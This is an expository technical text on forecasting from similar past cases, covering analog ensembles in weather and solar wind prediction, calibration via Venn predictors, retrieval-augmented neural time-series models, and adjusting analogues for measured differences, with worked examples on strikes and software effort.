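
F is the new forecast for time t, and A is a past one for time s. The index i runs over a few predicted variables, such as wind speed, wind direction and pressure, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of past forecasts of variable i. The index j covers a short window on either side of the forecast time, so a forecast of rising wind matches past forecasts of rising wind.

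About a year of forecasts can contain good analogues because the match involves only a few numbers at one place. The model's prediction already includes the physics of the present storm, so the past cases are needed only to show what weather followed similar predictions. This also corrects the model's systematic errors. If stations have usually measured 10 metres per second when the model forecast 12, the ensemble centres on 10 without anyone estimating the bias.

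The alternative is a dynamical ensemble, in which forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce strong wind. Delle Monache and colleagues compared it with the analog ensemble for wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 stations in the United States. They used 21 runs for the dynamical ensemble and statistically corrected its output. The analog ensemble, which used a single model run, was at least as skilful, and its probabilities agreed well with observed frequencies.

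A dynamical ensemble can still represent uncertainty about how the current weather will develop that past cases miss. If two storms may or may not merge tomorrow, some model runs will merge them and others will not, whereas the analogues only show how far off similar past forecasts were. Eckel and Delle Monache (2016), in *A Hybrid NWP–Analog Ensemble*, say the analog ensemble needs little or no calibration but warn that it may miss this kind of error growth. They therefore found analogues for each member of a small dynamical ensemble. This hybrid was the best of their methods for temperature but did worse than the others for wind.

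### Rare events have few neighbours

Suppose the model forecasts a wind of 30 metres per second and has never before forecast more than 27. Every analogue is a weaker storm, so the pooled forecast will be too low. *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* reports this bias, which grows as the predicted event becomes rarer and is worst with a short record. Using a smaller pool helps only if some past cases are close. Otherwise the forecaster has to extrapolate, for instance by fitting a line through the analogues, which is a form of adjustment.

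The Hong Kong Observatory faces the problem with heavy rain, which falls on about 7% of days. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (Tsoi, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the forecast weather map with maps from 1979 to 2020 and pools the 25 closest days. A neural network compresses the maps for 60 weather variables, and an automatic search assigns each variable a weight. To weight each day, the system divides the share of its rain class among the 25 analogues by that class's share in the long-run record, squares the result and multiplies it by the day's similarity. If a class is rarer among the analogues than in the record, its days get a weight of zero.

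In an invented example, 5 of the 25 similar days had heavy rain (50 mm each), 3 moderate (15 mm), 14 light (4 mm) and 3 none. The plain average is 14 mm, which is a moderate day. Heavy rain makes up 20% of these days but only 7.09% of all days, so each heavy day's similarity is multiplied by about 8, compared with 2.4 for a light day and zero for a dry one. If the days are equally similar, the weighted average is 28 mm, and the forecast becomes heavy rain. This weighting exaggerates every departure from the base rate, whereas shrinkage reduces it. It makes sense for a warning service that would rather raise a false alarm than miss a flood, but a probability calculated this way would be overconfident.

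From May 2019 to April 2022, the new system correctly forecast 38 of 73 days of heavy rain one day ahead, while the old system correctly forecast 16 of 74. The new system forecast heavy rain on 67 days, close to the true number, and the old system on only 33. But the new system also predicted light rain on 112 dry days, compared with 79 for the old one. Nine days ahead, it correctly forecast 18 of 73 heavy-rain days. The new system uses different data, variables and matching as well as different weights, so the gain can't be credited to the pooling rule alone. Its output is a rain class rather than a probability, so its calibration remains untested. Forecasters at the Observatory have used the system since May 2022 and can see all 25 past days on which each forecast is based.

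Tsoi and colleagues suspect that always pooling 25 days is too many for rare weather, since the archive may not hold that many good matches. They suggest pooling fewer days in the dry season or leaving out any day below a similarity threshold. A threshold would also let the system report when it has found only, say, four good matches, which isn't apparent when it always returns 25.

### Pooling a model's past errors

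The solar wind is a stream of charged particles from the Sun, and its speed affects magnetic storms on Earth. In *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios*, da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues (2026) add probabilities to the forecasts of a physics-based model that predicts a single speed. They describe each situation by the last 12 hours of measurements, the model's predictions for those hours, and its predictions for the days ahead. Two situations are therefore similar if the model has recently been wrong in the same way and now predicts the same kind of change.

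The program finds the 275 nearest of about 16,000 scenarios from 2010 to 2020 and weights each by the inverse square of its distance. It adds the model's error in each scenario to the model's present prediction, then fits the results with a *skew normal* distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Adding the errors is equivalent to shifting each past outcome slightly, by the difference between the present and past predictions, before pooling.

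Its calibration is very good. At lead times from one to seven days, the central range meant to contain half of the outcomes contained 50.0% to 50.6% of them. Across all ranges, the average gap between the intended and actual share was about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a baseline that draws a bell curve of fixed width around the model's prediction. The researchers chose the number of neighbours using the same calibration score on the same eleven years, which makes the result look a little better than it should. The baseline is also symmetric and doesn't correct the model's bias, so part of the improvement may come from correcting the curve's shape and position rather than from choosing similar scenarios.

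Using the mean of the curve instead of the model's own prediction also improved accuracy, reducing the typical error three days ahead from 103 to 87 km/s. The Sun turns once in about 27 days, so a simple rule is to repeat the speed from 27 days earlier, which has an error of 95 km/s. The original model did not beat that rule at any lead time, but the pooled forecast clearly did up to five days ahead.

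The 275 neighbours provide less evidence than 275 independent cases would, because the scenarios start six hours apart and many neighbours come from the same few days, so they largely repeat one another. Neither weighting by distance nor computing the effective number from the weights reveals this overlap, because the formula treats every case as independent.

Averaging also removes fluctuations when the forecast is a path over time. Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, pooled up to 2,000 past stretches of solar wind measurements, without a physics model. Their averaged forecasts did as well as repeating the latest value at short lead times and as well as using the long-run average at long ones. In between, they beat both of these simple rules for more than 60% of samples at a particular lead time. The averaged path was much smoother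 than real solar wind because the ups and downs of different analogues cancel out. Each individual analogue keeps its fluctuations, so a single case drawn from the pool suits a user who needs a realistic scenario, while the average suits one who needs the expected speed.

### When similarity does not help

A method called CRAFT draws whole futures in this way. Vercellino (2026), in *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories*, designed it for groups of related series, such as share prices. It adds *regimes*, which are recurring states like a calm or a turbulent market:

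1. The program sorts past price histories into regimes, and separately sorts what followed them into regimes.
2. It counts how often each future regime followed the regime that holds now, and shrinks these shares towards their overall averages.
3. It weights every past future by how likely its regime is and by how closely the history before it resembles the present.
4. It draws complete past futures according to these weights. A draw includes all the series at once, which preserves the way they moved together.

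If too few past cases share the present regime in every respect, the program looks for partial matches, then for similar regimes, and finally uses the whole record. This rule keeps the reference class as narrow as the number of cases allows.

Vercellino tested CRAFT on simulated returns for three assets, using 18 forecast dates. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes by adding it up over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better.

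| Method | Score | Share of outcomes in the 90% range | Error in correlation between assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw any past future at random | 0.02285 | 92.6% | 0.156 |
| Weight by similarity only | 0.02330 | 88.9% | 0.183 |
| CRAFT | 0.02378 | 90.7% | 0.131 |

Ignoring similarity gave the best score. The difference between CRAFT and plain similarity weighting was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.55), and 18 dates are too few to distinguish methods with such similar scores. CRAFT did best on the correlation between assets, but with so few dates that could also be chance.

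CRAFT's effective number of cases, which averaged 161, helps explain the result. The simulation had only 240 observations, with forecast dates between the 120th and the 234th, so CRAFT was using nearly all the history available at each date. The regimes therefore barely changed the weights, and CRAFT was close to drawing past cases at random. The simulated returns also depend only weakly on the previous ones. Choosing similar cases can improve a forecast only to the extent that similarity predicts the outcome, and when it doesn't, using fewer cases adds noise.

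### Ranges that come out too narrow

A pool also provides a forecast range. If 95% of 500 similar series went on to grow by between 2% and 30%, the obvious forecast is that range. Kang and colleagues found that such ranges can contain the outcome less often than they should. They attribute this to the chosen series being so similar that they vary less among themselves than the target's future does.

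To correct this, they widen the range by a percentage chosen separately for each target. The program hides the last part of the target's own history, forecasts it from similar series, tries every widening from 0% to 100%, and keeps the one whose ranges score best. Series that were harder to forecast needed more widening.

Even then the ranges were too narrow. Those meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 88.7% for yearly series, 86.9% for quarterly and 90.5% for monthly. Exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that extrapolates each series from its own recent values, covered fewer outcomes for yearly series (81.6%) and about as many for quarterly (85.1%) and monthly (90.7%). Averaging the two methods raised coverage to between 89.6% and 93.1%, and also gave the most accurate forecasts of the values themselves. Similar cases and the target's own history evidently contain different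 information.

### When pooling is calibrated by construction

Under some conditions, pooled frequencies are calibrated without correction. Suppose the ten old strikes and the target are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of the eleven could equally well have been the new one. If we knew only that eight of the eleven ended within 14 days, the target's chance of being among those eight would be exactly 8 in 11.

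The company does not know the target's outcome, so it calculates the share twice. If the target ends in time, the share is 8/11, or 73%, and if not, 7/11, or 64%. A method that reports both numbers is called a *Venn predictor*. *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) defines its output as the frequency of the event within the target's class, computed once for each possible outcome. The number that matches the actual outcome is guaranteed to be calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. In a class with n past cases, the two numbers differ by 1/(n + 1), so the difference hardly matters with a hundred strikes but is 25 points with three. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) recommends reading a wide gap as a sign of low confidence.

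The raw share of past cases has no such guarantee. Suppose the true probability that a strike ends in time varies between groups of strikes and is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. When all ten past strikes in a group ended in time, the raw share gives a forecast of 100%, but the next strike in such groups ends in time only about 92% of the time. Shrinkage with two pseudo-cases at 0.5 gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), which matches that rate. The raw share from a small pool is therefore overconfident at the extremes even when every case is comparable, and shrinkage corrects this if the assumed spread of probabilities is right.

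The guarantee also requires a rule that sorts all cases, including the target, into classes by the same criteria. If strike A is in B's class, B must be in A's. Pools of nearest neighbours don't always meet this requirement. A strike at a remote Arctic port has ten nearest neighbours, but it may not be among the ten nearest of any of them. Such a target lies at the edge of its own pool, as the record wind did, and the pooled share can be consistently wrong for it.

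The company can restore the guarantee by grouping strikes with a fixed rule, such as port size and whether there is a mediator, or by using the neighbours to form the groups. In the second case, it finds the ten nearest other strikes for each strike on file and for the target, and counts how many ended in time. It then takes all the strikes with the same count as the target and uses the share that ended in time as the forecast. If the target has seven neighbours that ended in time, but only 60% of the strikes with that count did, the forecast is roughly 60%. To keep the guarantee exact, the company has to repeat the calculation for both possible outcomes of the target.

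Putting every strike in a single class would also give calibrated forecasts, but they would be no more useful than a fixed base rate. *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (2022) treats the choice of classes as the old reference class problem, in which narrower classes are more specific but contain fewer cases. Exchangeability is harder to satisfy, since it fails if strikes cluster in waves or a new labour law has changed how long they last.

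## Neural time-series models that look up similar histories

A pooled forecast uses the archive every time, but a neural network normally uses it only during training. In training, the network forecasts many past stretches of data and adjusts its *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Afterwards it forecasts from its weights and a recent window of the target series. Retrieval-augmented models keep the archive and search it for each forecast.

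Retrieval can help a model use rare cases and new ones. The model's weights mainly capture recurring patterns, so something that happened once in ten years may leave little trace in them, but a search can still find it. The model's owner can also add new cases without retraining it. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) treats retrieval as a way to adapt a trained model without changing its weights.

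In *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) used artificial series to test how much retrieval helps with rare patterns. They inserted short patterns into a smoothly varying history, with each pattern appearing one, two or four times in the training data. Retrieval reduced the error by 14.7% for patterns that appeared once and by 9.2% for those that appeared four times. When the patterns moved up and down at random, which left a network little to learn except the exact shape, the reductions were 31.5% and 16.0%. The archive in these tests was guaranteed to contain a good match, which is not true of real archives.

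### How RAFT makes a forecast

Han and colleagues call their model RAFT. To forecast the next 96 values of a series from the last 720, it goes through these steps:

1. The program cuts the training history into every possible stretch of 720 values and pairs each one with the 96 values that followed. During training it leaves out stretches that overlap the target window.
2. It subtracts the last value of each stretch from the whole stretch, so that a series around 50 can match a series around 500.
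3. It computes the correlation between the target window and every stored window. Correlation is high when two series rise and fall together, whatever the size of their movements.
4. It keeps the m best matches (between 1 and 20) and gives each a weight that depends on its correlation ρᵢ.
5. It averages the continuations of those matches, using the weights.
6. It repeats the search on copies of the data averaged over blocks of two and four values, which bring out slower movements.
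7. One layer of the network turns the target window into a draft forecast, and others transform the retrieved averages. A final layer combines them, and the program adds back the target's last value.

The weights in step 4 are:

wᵢ = exp(ρᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(ρⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the retained matches, and τ, usually 0.1, controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. At τ = 0.1, three matches with correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 get weights of 55%, 33% and 12%.

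Up to step 5, this is pooling with a simple adjustment for level. In step 7, unlike in plain averaging of neighbours, training determines how far the forecast follows the retrieved average. But RAFT's layers are linear, so this reliance is the same for every target. The weights in step 4 always add up to 1, so the forecast relies on the matches as heavily when the best one has a correlation of 0.3 as when it has 0.95.

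The number of cases makes little difference when the network combines them with its own forecast. On four datasets of transformer temperatures, using 20 cases instead of one reduced the error by at most 2%.

### Adding a lookup to a foundation model

Developers train a *time-series foundation model* once, on series from many fields, then use it on series it was never trained on. *TS-RAG* (2025) adds retrieval to one such model, Chronos-Bolt, without changing its weights. It embeds the target window and finds the stored windows with the closest embeddings. A small trained network scores each retrieved window's continuation against Chronos-Bolt's internal representation of the target, then adds a weighted mix of the continuations to that representation. Chronos-Bolt's output layer turns the result into a forecast. How much the forecast relies on each case can therefore vary from one target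 to the next, unlike in RAFT.

The simplest alternative, which needs no extra training, is to place the most similar past series and its continuation before the target window and give the model the combined series. Tire, Taga and colleagues (2024) do this in a paper with the same title as Han and colleagues'. The method works only if the model can use the repetition. The smallest Chronos model could not, even when the retrieved example was the target itself, future values included, but two larger ones could. Three methods of other kinds, including the classical statistical method ARIMA, did not improve on average or got worse.

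*ROAR* (2026) makes the adjustment explicit. It rescales each retrieved continuation to the target's level and variability, in two ways. Suppose a port has recently handled 60 containers an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and 65 in the last hour. A past stretch averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 20, ended at 120 and was followed by 130. The continuation was 1.5 standard deviations above the past average, which corresponds to 75 containers for the target. It was also half a standard deviation above the last past value, which corresponds to 70. A trained network weights all such candidates to form a proposal, and the final forecast is:

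forecast = base + u × (proposal − base)

Here base is the retrieval-augmented model's own forecast, and u is a number between 0 and 1 that a second network outputs for each target. Shrinkage has the same form, with the broader base rate in place of the model's forecast.

### Gains by dataset

Forecasts are usually scored by mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and actual values. The table shows the change in this error when retrieval is added to the same model, so negative numbers are improvements. Han and colleagues also tested a version of RAFT that retrieves stretches of past data at random. In the table, RAFT forecasts 96 steps ahead and TS-RAG forecasts 64. The ETT datasets record the temperatures of electricity transformers, hourly (h) or every 15 minutes (m).

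| Dataset | RAFT, similar stretches | RAFT, random stretches | TS-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | −3.2% | +0.8% | −1.6% |
| ETTh2 | −2.1% | 0.0% | −2.6% |
| ETTm1 | −1.3% | −0.3% | −6.5% |
| ETTm2 | −1.8% | +2.4% | −1.4% |
| Electricity use | −7.0% | +4.9% | −1.1% |
| Weather | −9.3% | +3.3% | −4.7% |
| Road traffic | −7.8% | +0.7% | not tested |
| Exchange rates | +2.2% | +3.4% | −6.8% |

Retrieving random stretches gave no real improvement anywhere, so RAFT's gains do come from similarity, but most are small. On exchange rates RAFT did better without retrieval, although Han and colleagues describe the full model as the best on every dataset. Averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 days, RAFT's error on exchange rates was 0.441, against 0.297 for DLinear, a simple linear model.

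TS-RAG's largest reported gain was on exchange rates, but *ROAR* found no gain there when it reran the comparison, with TS-RAG and plain Chronos-Bolt both having an error of 0.067. TS-RAG's average gain across seven datasets was 1.4% in these tests, compared with 3.5% in the original paper. The method of Tire and colleagues, applied to Chronos-Bolt, was slightly worse than no retrieval (0.204 against 0.201). ROAR's own method had an error of 0.187, 7% lower than Chronos-Bolt's.

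These comparisons also mix the effect of retrieval with the effect of having more data about the target. The foundation model with retrieval can search the training portion of the target dataset, while the plain one gets only the latest 512 values, so part of the gain comes from the extra data. TS-RAG's results fit this, since its error was lowest when the case base came from the same dataset.

### When the recent window is long enough

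Retrieval adds less when the recent window already shows the pattern. A three-hour window of 15-minute temperature readings cannot show the shape of the daily cycle, but an archive can. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* by cutting the window to 12 values and comparing several retrieval methods with a rule that repeats the last full day or week.

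The rule of repeating yesterday's values beat the average of six trained networks on four of seven datasets, by 8% to 44%. On the other three, which have weak cycles or cycles that differ between variables, it was worse than the networks by 4% to 25%. The rule also beat RAFT on ETTm1 (a 44% reduction in error against 21%), roughly matched it on electricity use, and did worse on ETTh1. Repeating yesterday is a lookup too, but it uses a fixed time lag and needs no measure of similarity.

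The benefit of the researchers' own small lookup method disappeared on every dataset where it had helped as they lengthened the window to 96 values. In 1,656 runs on artificial series, the window length at which the benefit ended rose with cycle length (correlation 0.71) but not with forecast horizon (−0.23). Most of the benefit disappeared when the artificial patterns recurred at random times instead of in a cycle.

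A 12-value window is a stress test that few forecasters would choose, but *Model-agnostic Retrieval-Augmented Extended Forecasting for time series* (2026) also found that retrieval helped foundation models less as the window grew. One model gained 15.8% with a window of 32 values. The average gain across models was about 6% with 256 values and −0.07% with 512.

Retrieval improved RAFT's forecasts by 7% to 9% on electricity, weather and traffic with windows of 720 values, so long windows don't always remove the benefit. But RAFT without retrieval is only a linear model, and the stronger Chronos-Bolt gained just 1% on electricity. Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* that RAFT with 720 values beats models with longer windows on ETTh1, with an error of 0.379. Han and colleagues got the same error from RAFT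 without retrieval when forecasting 96 steps ahead, so retrieval may contribute little to that advantage.

### Useful cases are hard to recognise in advance

*ROAR* also reports that for 46% of targets, at least one of TS-RAG's retrieved continuations was closer to the truth than Chronos-Bolt's forecast, compared with 31% when continuations were drawn at random. On the targets that had a better candidate, using the best one would have halved the error, but TS-RAG achieved only 5% of that reduction and made 38% of those forecasts worse. Cross-RAG, a related system, achieved 20% of the reduction.

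The unused 95% overstates what a better method could gain, because the best of ten candidates, picked with hindsight, owes some of its accuracy to luck. Similarity scores barely helped in choosing among the retrieved candidates. The correlation between similarity rank and accuracy was about 0.04, and the most similar candidate was the best no more often than chance. Replacing the model's forecast with the most similar continuation that Cross-RAG retrieved raised the squared error by 392%.

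Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the similarity of the windows and the similarity of what followed, but they were comparing whole datasets. The two results are compatible because similarity can identify a promising group of cases without showing which member of the group to trust. That favours pooling the group over adjusting from its closest member. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) describes a system, SARAF, that goes further by accepting somewhat less similar cases to get a more varied set.

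Retrieving poor matches can be worse than retrieving none. *GNA* (2026) reports a test on five datasets in which each target received the neighbours of a different target, in both training and testing. The error rose by a median of 21%, while removing retrieval raised it by 8%. The network could have learned during training to ignore the irrelevant cases, but it did not fully do so.

### Overlap between the archive and the test

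Tire and colleagues avoid information leakage by searching only values from before the forecast period. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out a subtle mistake in a common formula for repeating the last cycle. The formula copies the value from exactly one cycle earlier, so it uses future data as soon as the forecast reaches more than one cycle ahead.

A foundation model's training data may include the test series, a risk that a date filter on the archive cannot remove. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) also describes indirect contamination, where the training data include a closely related series, such as one from another sensor that recorded the same weather. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes documented leaks that improved test scores by more than 50%, far more than any average gain from retrieval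 reported above. Such leakage could also hide a benefit of retrieval if the model without retrieval has already memorised what the lookup would find.

### Few studies check the ranges

RAFT and TS-RAG report only the errors of single-number forecasts, which don't measure calibration. Chronos-Bolt produces a range, but ROAR shifts the whole range by the same amount as the central forecast, so its width stays the same even when the retrieved cases disagree widely. Ranges also need checking in models that don't use retrieval. For the foundation model in *t₀* (2026), half of all outcomes fell below the median forecast, as they should, but the ranges contained too few outcomes.

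Jin, Lee and Kim (2026) do test coverage in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*. Like the solar wind method, theirs retrieves a forecaster's past errors in similar situations, 64 by default. It uses the larger errors above and below the forecast to set the two ends of a range. It then calculates how much wider or narrower the ranges in a separate period should have been to contain 90% of outcomes, and multiplies the width of later ranges by that factor. This last step is a form of *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of a range from the forecaster's errors on data held back from training.

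Without the correction, coverage fell 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points short of 90% in three of four tests. With it, coverage was between 90.2% and 92.0% in all eight combinations of dataset and forecaster. The retrieved errors still made the ranges more useful. On solar power data, with one of the forecasters, the ranges were about half as wide as those from a fixed-width method, probably in part because the similar cases separate night from day. The theoretical guarantee requires the corrected errors to behave the same way in the later period as in the checking period, and a sudden change in conditions would violate that requirement.

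### Searching for explanations in text

A time series often depends on something its own history does not show, such as planned maintenance at a power station. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find such information. The benchmark has 279 forecasting tasks and a collection of generated documents, some with useful evidence and others with *distractors*, plausible statements that should not affect the forecast or would push it the wrong way. A distractor might describe the right event at the wrong power station, or a trend that contradicts the recorded series. The agents look for context about the target, not for similar past cases.

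Four of the five search agents recovered between 3.3% and 4.3% of the supporting evidence, and the fifth, OpenAI's Codex, recovered 27.9%. The four avoided only 21% to 29% of the distractors, and Codex avoided 42%. The researchers then gave the agents' findings to forecasting systems and scored the results with a scaled version of the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better:

| Context supplied | Gemini, prompted directly | MoiraiAgent |
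|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Correct context | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Found by Codex | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| Found by the other four agents | 0.566 to 0.649 | 0.421 to 0.548 |

Correct context improved both forecasters considerably, so they could use it. Context from the four weaker agents made the forecasts much worse than no context. Codex's findings helped slightly, but the improvement was clear only with MoiraiAgent, which combines a language model with numerical forecasting. In a separate test on a subset of tasks, removing unsupported material from Codex's findings closed about half the gap to forecasts made with the correct context.

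The distractors are designed to mislead, so an ordinary search might do less damage. But real sources conflict and vary in reliability in ways that the generated documents do not, which could make the task harder. Agents most often accepted distractors that contradicted the target's own recorded history, and a forecaster can check for such contradictions before using any retrieved material.

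## Adjusting a past case for measured differences

Even a good search returns cases that differ from the target, and sometimes most of them differ in the same way. If the forecaster can measure that difference and knows roughly how much it affects the outcome, adjusting for it can remove most of the resulting error.

Suppose that among cases like the target, the outcome y rises or falls in a roughly straight line with some feature x, and that the slope of the line is β. Apart from chance, the neighbours' average outcome ȳ lies on this line at their average feature value x̄. The target's expected outcome lies on the same line at its own value, x*. Moving from one point to the other changes the outcome by the slope times the distance, so the forecast is:

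forecast = ȳ + b(x* − x̄)

Here b is the forecaster's estimate of β. Suppose a weather model predicts a record wind of 30 metres per second. Its closest past forecasts averaged 25, and the wind that followed averaged 22. If the measured wind typically rises by 0.9 for each extra metre per second in the model's forecast, b is 0.9 and the adjusted forecast is 22 + 0.9 × (30 − 25), or 26.5. Setting b to 0 gives plain pooling, which forecasts 22. Setting it to 1 gives 27, the same as adding the model's average past error of −3 to its present prediction, as the solar wind method does.

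Correcting each neighbour by b(x* − xᵢ) and then averaging gives the same forecast as averaging first and then correcting the average by b(x* − x̄). A forecaster can therefore both pool cases and adjust for their differences, choosing the number of cases separately from the correction.

### The strike forecast without a mediator

The company's pooled forecast is 70%, but eight of its ten past strikes had a mediator and the new one has none. For yes-or-no events, forecasters usually adjust the *odds*, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose mediation triples the odds of an early end. The natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, turns this multiplication into addition, and no correction can push the forecast below 0% or above 100%. The calculation is:

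1. The pooled log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85.
2. The share of cases with a mediator is 0.8 among the neighbours and 0 for the target, a difference of −0.8.
3. Tripling the odds adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds, so the correction is −0.8 × 1.10, or −0.88.
4. The adjusted log-odds are −0.03, which is a probability of 49%.

This is a slight approximation, because the log-odds of a mixed group are not exactly the average of its members' log-odds. The exact answer is 50%. If strikes end in time 75% of the time with a mediator (odds of 3) and 50% of the time without one (odds of 1), a group with 80% mediated strikes has a rate of 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%, or 70%. Ten strikes would have this rate if six of the eight mediated ones and one of the other two ended in time.

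If the true probability is 50%, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.29 instead of 0.25. This 0.04 increase equals the difference in resolution between the sorter and the base-rate forecaster in the earlier example. The correction assumes that mediation causes disputes to end earlier, and that mediators do not simply join the easier disputes.

### How accurate the estimated effect must be

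If a measured feature has a true effect of β on the log-odds and an estimated effect of b, adjusting for it changes the pooled forecast's error from β to (β − b) times the gap between the neighbours and the target on that feature. Adjusting therefore helps when the error in the estimated effect is smaller than the effect itself. For example, if mediation triples the odds, any estimate between no effect and a ninefold increase improves the forecast. An estimate makes the forecast worse if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true effect on the log-odds scale.

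The company's ten strikes are too few to meet this condition. The standard error of a log-odds effect is roughly the square root of the sum of one over each count. Six mediated strikes ended in time and two did not, while one unmediated strike ended in time and one did not, so the standard error is √(1/6 + 1/2 + 1 + 1), or 1.63. The estimated effect is only 1.10, so the data are consistent with anything from an eightfold fall in the odds to a 70-fold rise. With the same mix of strikes, the company would need more than about 22 before its own estimate was likely to do more good than harm. It could instead take the effect from a larger collection, such as strikes in other industries.

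An uncertain estimate can still justify a partial correction. If s is the standard error, applying a fraction β²/(β² + s²) of the correction minimises the expected squared error. That fraction is 31% here, which would lower the forecast from 70% to 64%. This is shrinkage again, now of the correction towards zero, and the forecaster has to know roughly how large such effects tend to be.

The same arithmetic compares an adjusted analogue with a pool. Suppose a mediator shortens a strike by five days, the company's estimate of this effect has a standard error of two days, and otherwise comparable strikes vary in length with a standard deviation of eight days. The closest analogue had a mediator, as did eight of the ten pooled strikes. The table gives the typical error in forecasting the new strike's expected length:

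| Cases used | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Closest analogue | 9.4 days | 8.2 days |
| Ten strikes | 4.7 days | 3.0 days |

The adjusted analogue does worse than the uncorrected pool because the correction removes the difference due to the mediator but none of the chance variation in a single strike. It would beat the uncorrected pool only if otherwise comparable strikes varied by less than about 3.7 days. Correcting the whole pool is best in either case.

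### Analogues in chaotic systems

Weather is *chaotic*, meaning small differences in the starting state grow quickly. Researchers have studied adjustment most precisely in simple simulated systems that are also chaotic. *The Analog Data Assimilation* (Lguensat, Tandeo and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to forecast from neighbours. A *locally constant* forecast averages what followed the neighbours. A *locally incremental* forecast averages the neighbours' changes and adds the result to the target's present state. A *locally linear* forecast fits a regression from the neighbours' starting states to their later ones and applies it to the target.

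Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, show that all three are the same formula with different slopes, and derive the error of each:

| Forecast | Slope used | Error due to the starting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Locally constant | 0 | true slope × gap |
| Locally incremental | 1 | (true slope − 1) × gap |
| Locally linear | estimated from the neighbours | only smaller terms, such as the squared distance to the neighbours |

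With several variables, the slope becomes a table showing how each variable's starting value affects each variable's later value. Over a very short time the state hardly changes, so the true slope is close to 1 and the incremental forecast is almost as good as the regression. Over longer times the true slope can be far from 1, and the incremental forecast may be worse than plain pooling.

All three forecasts also have a second error when the past cases followed different rules from the target, and a regression on starting states cannot remove it. In the strike example, a new labour law would cause this error, and correcting for the mediator would not account for the law.

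The regression needs enough neighbours to estimate its slopes. Platzer and colleagues simulated a chaotic system with eight variables and used nine neighbours, just enough to fit eight slopes and a constant. In one example, the typical error in the estimated slopes was 2.66. It fell to 0.19 when they first compressed the variables into the few combinations that varied most among the neighbours, and to 0.10 when they instead forecast each variable from only itself and the four variables closest to it in the system. The second method relies on knowing which variables directly affect which others.

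Adjustment also cannot use a feature that does not vary among the neighbours. If all ten strikes had a mediator, the company could not estimate the mediator's effect from them. Platzer and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the target has the same value of the feature as its neighbours. It would matter for the shipping company, because its target strike has no mediator.

Platzer and colleagues derive a ranking that puts the regression first, the incremental forecast second and pooling last, and say that it agrees with Lguensat and colleagues' numerical experiments. The simulations by Platzer and colleagues test how well the regression recovers the slopes, not how much forecasts improve. Lguensat and colleagues expect the simpler methods to do about as well when the true relationship is flat. They expect the regression and the incremental forecast to help most when the target lies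 near or beyond the edge of its neighbours, as a record wind does.

In one study, extreme events remained hard to forecast after adjustment, even with about four million past values to search. Frogé, Granero-Belinchón and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between unpredictability and intermittency in shell models of turbulence and experiments*, forecast the speed of turbulent flow one step ahead from the last three values, using a regression fitted to the 70 closest past matches. In a simulated flow, the errors for slow, large-scale movements were several orders of magnitude smaller than the changes being forecast, but for fast, small-scale movements they were about as large as the changes, and sometimes larger. The worst errors came with the most violent changes. The estimated uncertainty, based on how widely the matches scattered around the regression, also grew from large scales to small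 ones, so a forecaster can use that scatter as a warning that the adjusted forecast is unreliable.

### Estimating software projects

Software companies often estimate how much work a new project will take from similar finished projects, and researchers have directly compared pooling with adjustment on this task, with conflicting results. *Model tree based adaption strategy for software effort estimation by analogy* (2017) cites earlier work in which adjustment rules brought no significant improvement. In 2012, Azzeh compared eight techniques on seven datasets and found that none was best on all of them. *A stability assessment of solution adaptation techniques for analogy-based software effort estimation* (2017), by Phannachitta, Keung and colleagues, tested the same eight on 12 datasets with 951 projects.

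Two of the eight techniques only average the neighbours' effort, either equally or with more weight on closer projects. Three adjust for project size, measured for instance in lines of code. The simplest multiplies the neighbours' average effort by the new project's size and divides by the neighbours' average size. If the neighbours averaged 1,000 hours and 200 units of size, the estimate for a project of 300 units would be 1,500 hours.

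Another size correction, called regression toward the mean, moves the neighbours' hours per unit toward the average for comparable projects before multiplying by the new project's size. The neighbours needed 5 hours per unit. If comparable projects as a whole averaged 8, and the correlation between estimated and actual rates is 0.5, the rate moves halfway, to 6.5 hours per unit. The forecast is then 1,950 hours.

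The last three techniques use all the available features. One weights projects by their overall similarity, another learns corrections with a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions), and the third learns them with a neural network.

Phannachitta and colleagues combined each technique with four ways of selecting features, which made 32 versions. They forecast each project from all the others, measured five kinds of error and counted how often each version significantly beat another. Versions that corrected for size took 12 of the top 14 places, and the two best both used regression toward the mean. The pooling techniques came next on average, and the three that used all the features came last.

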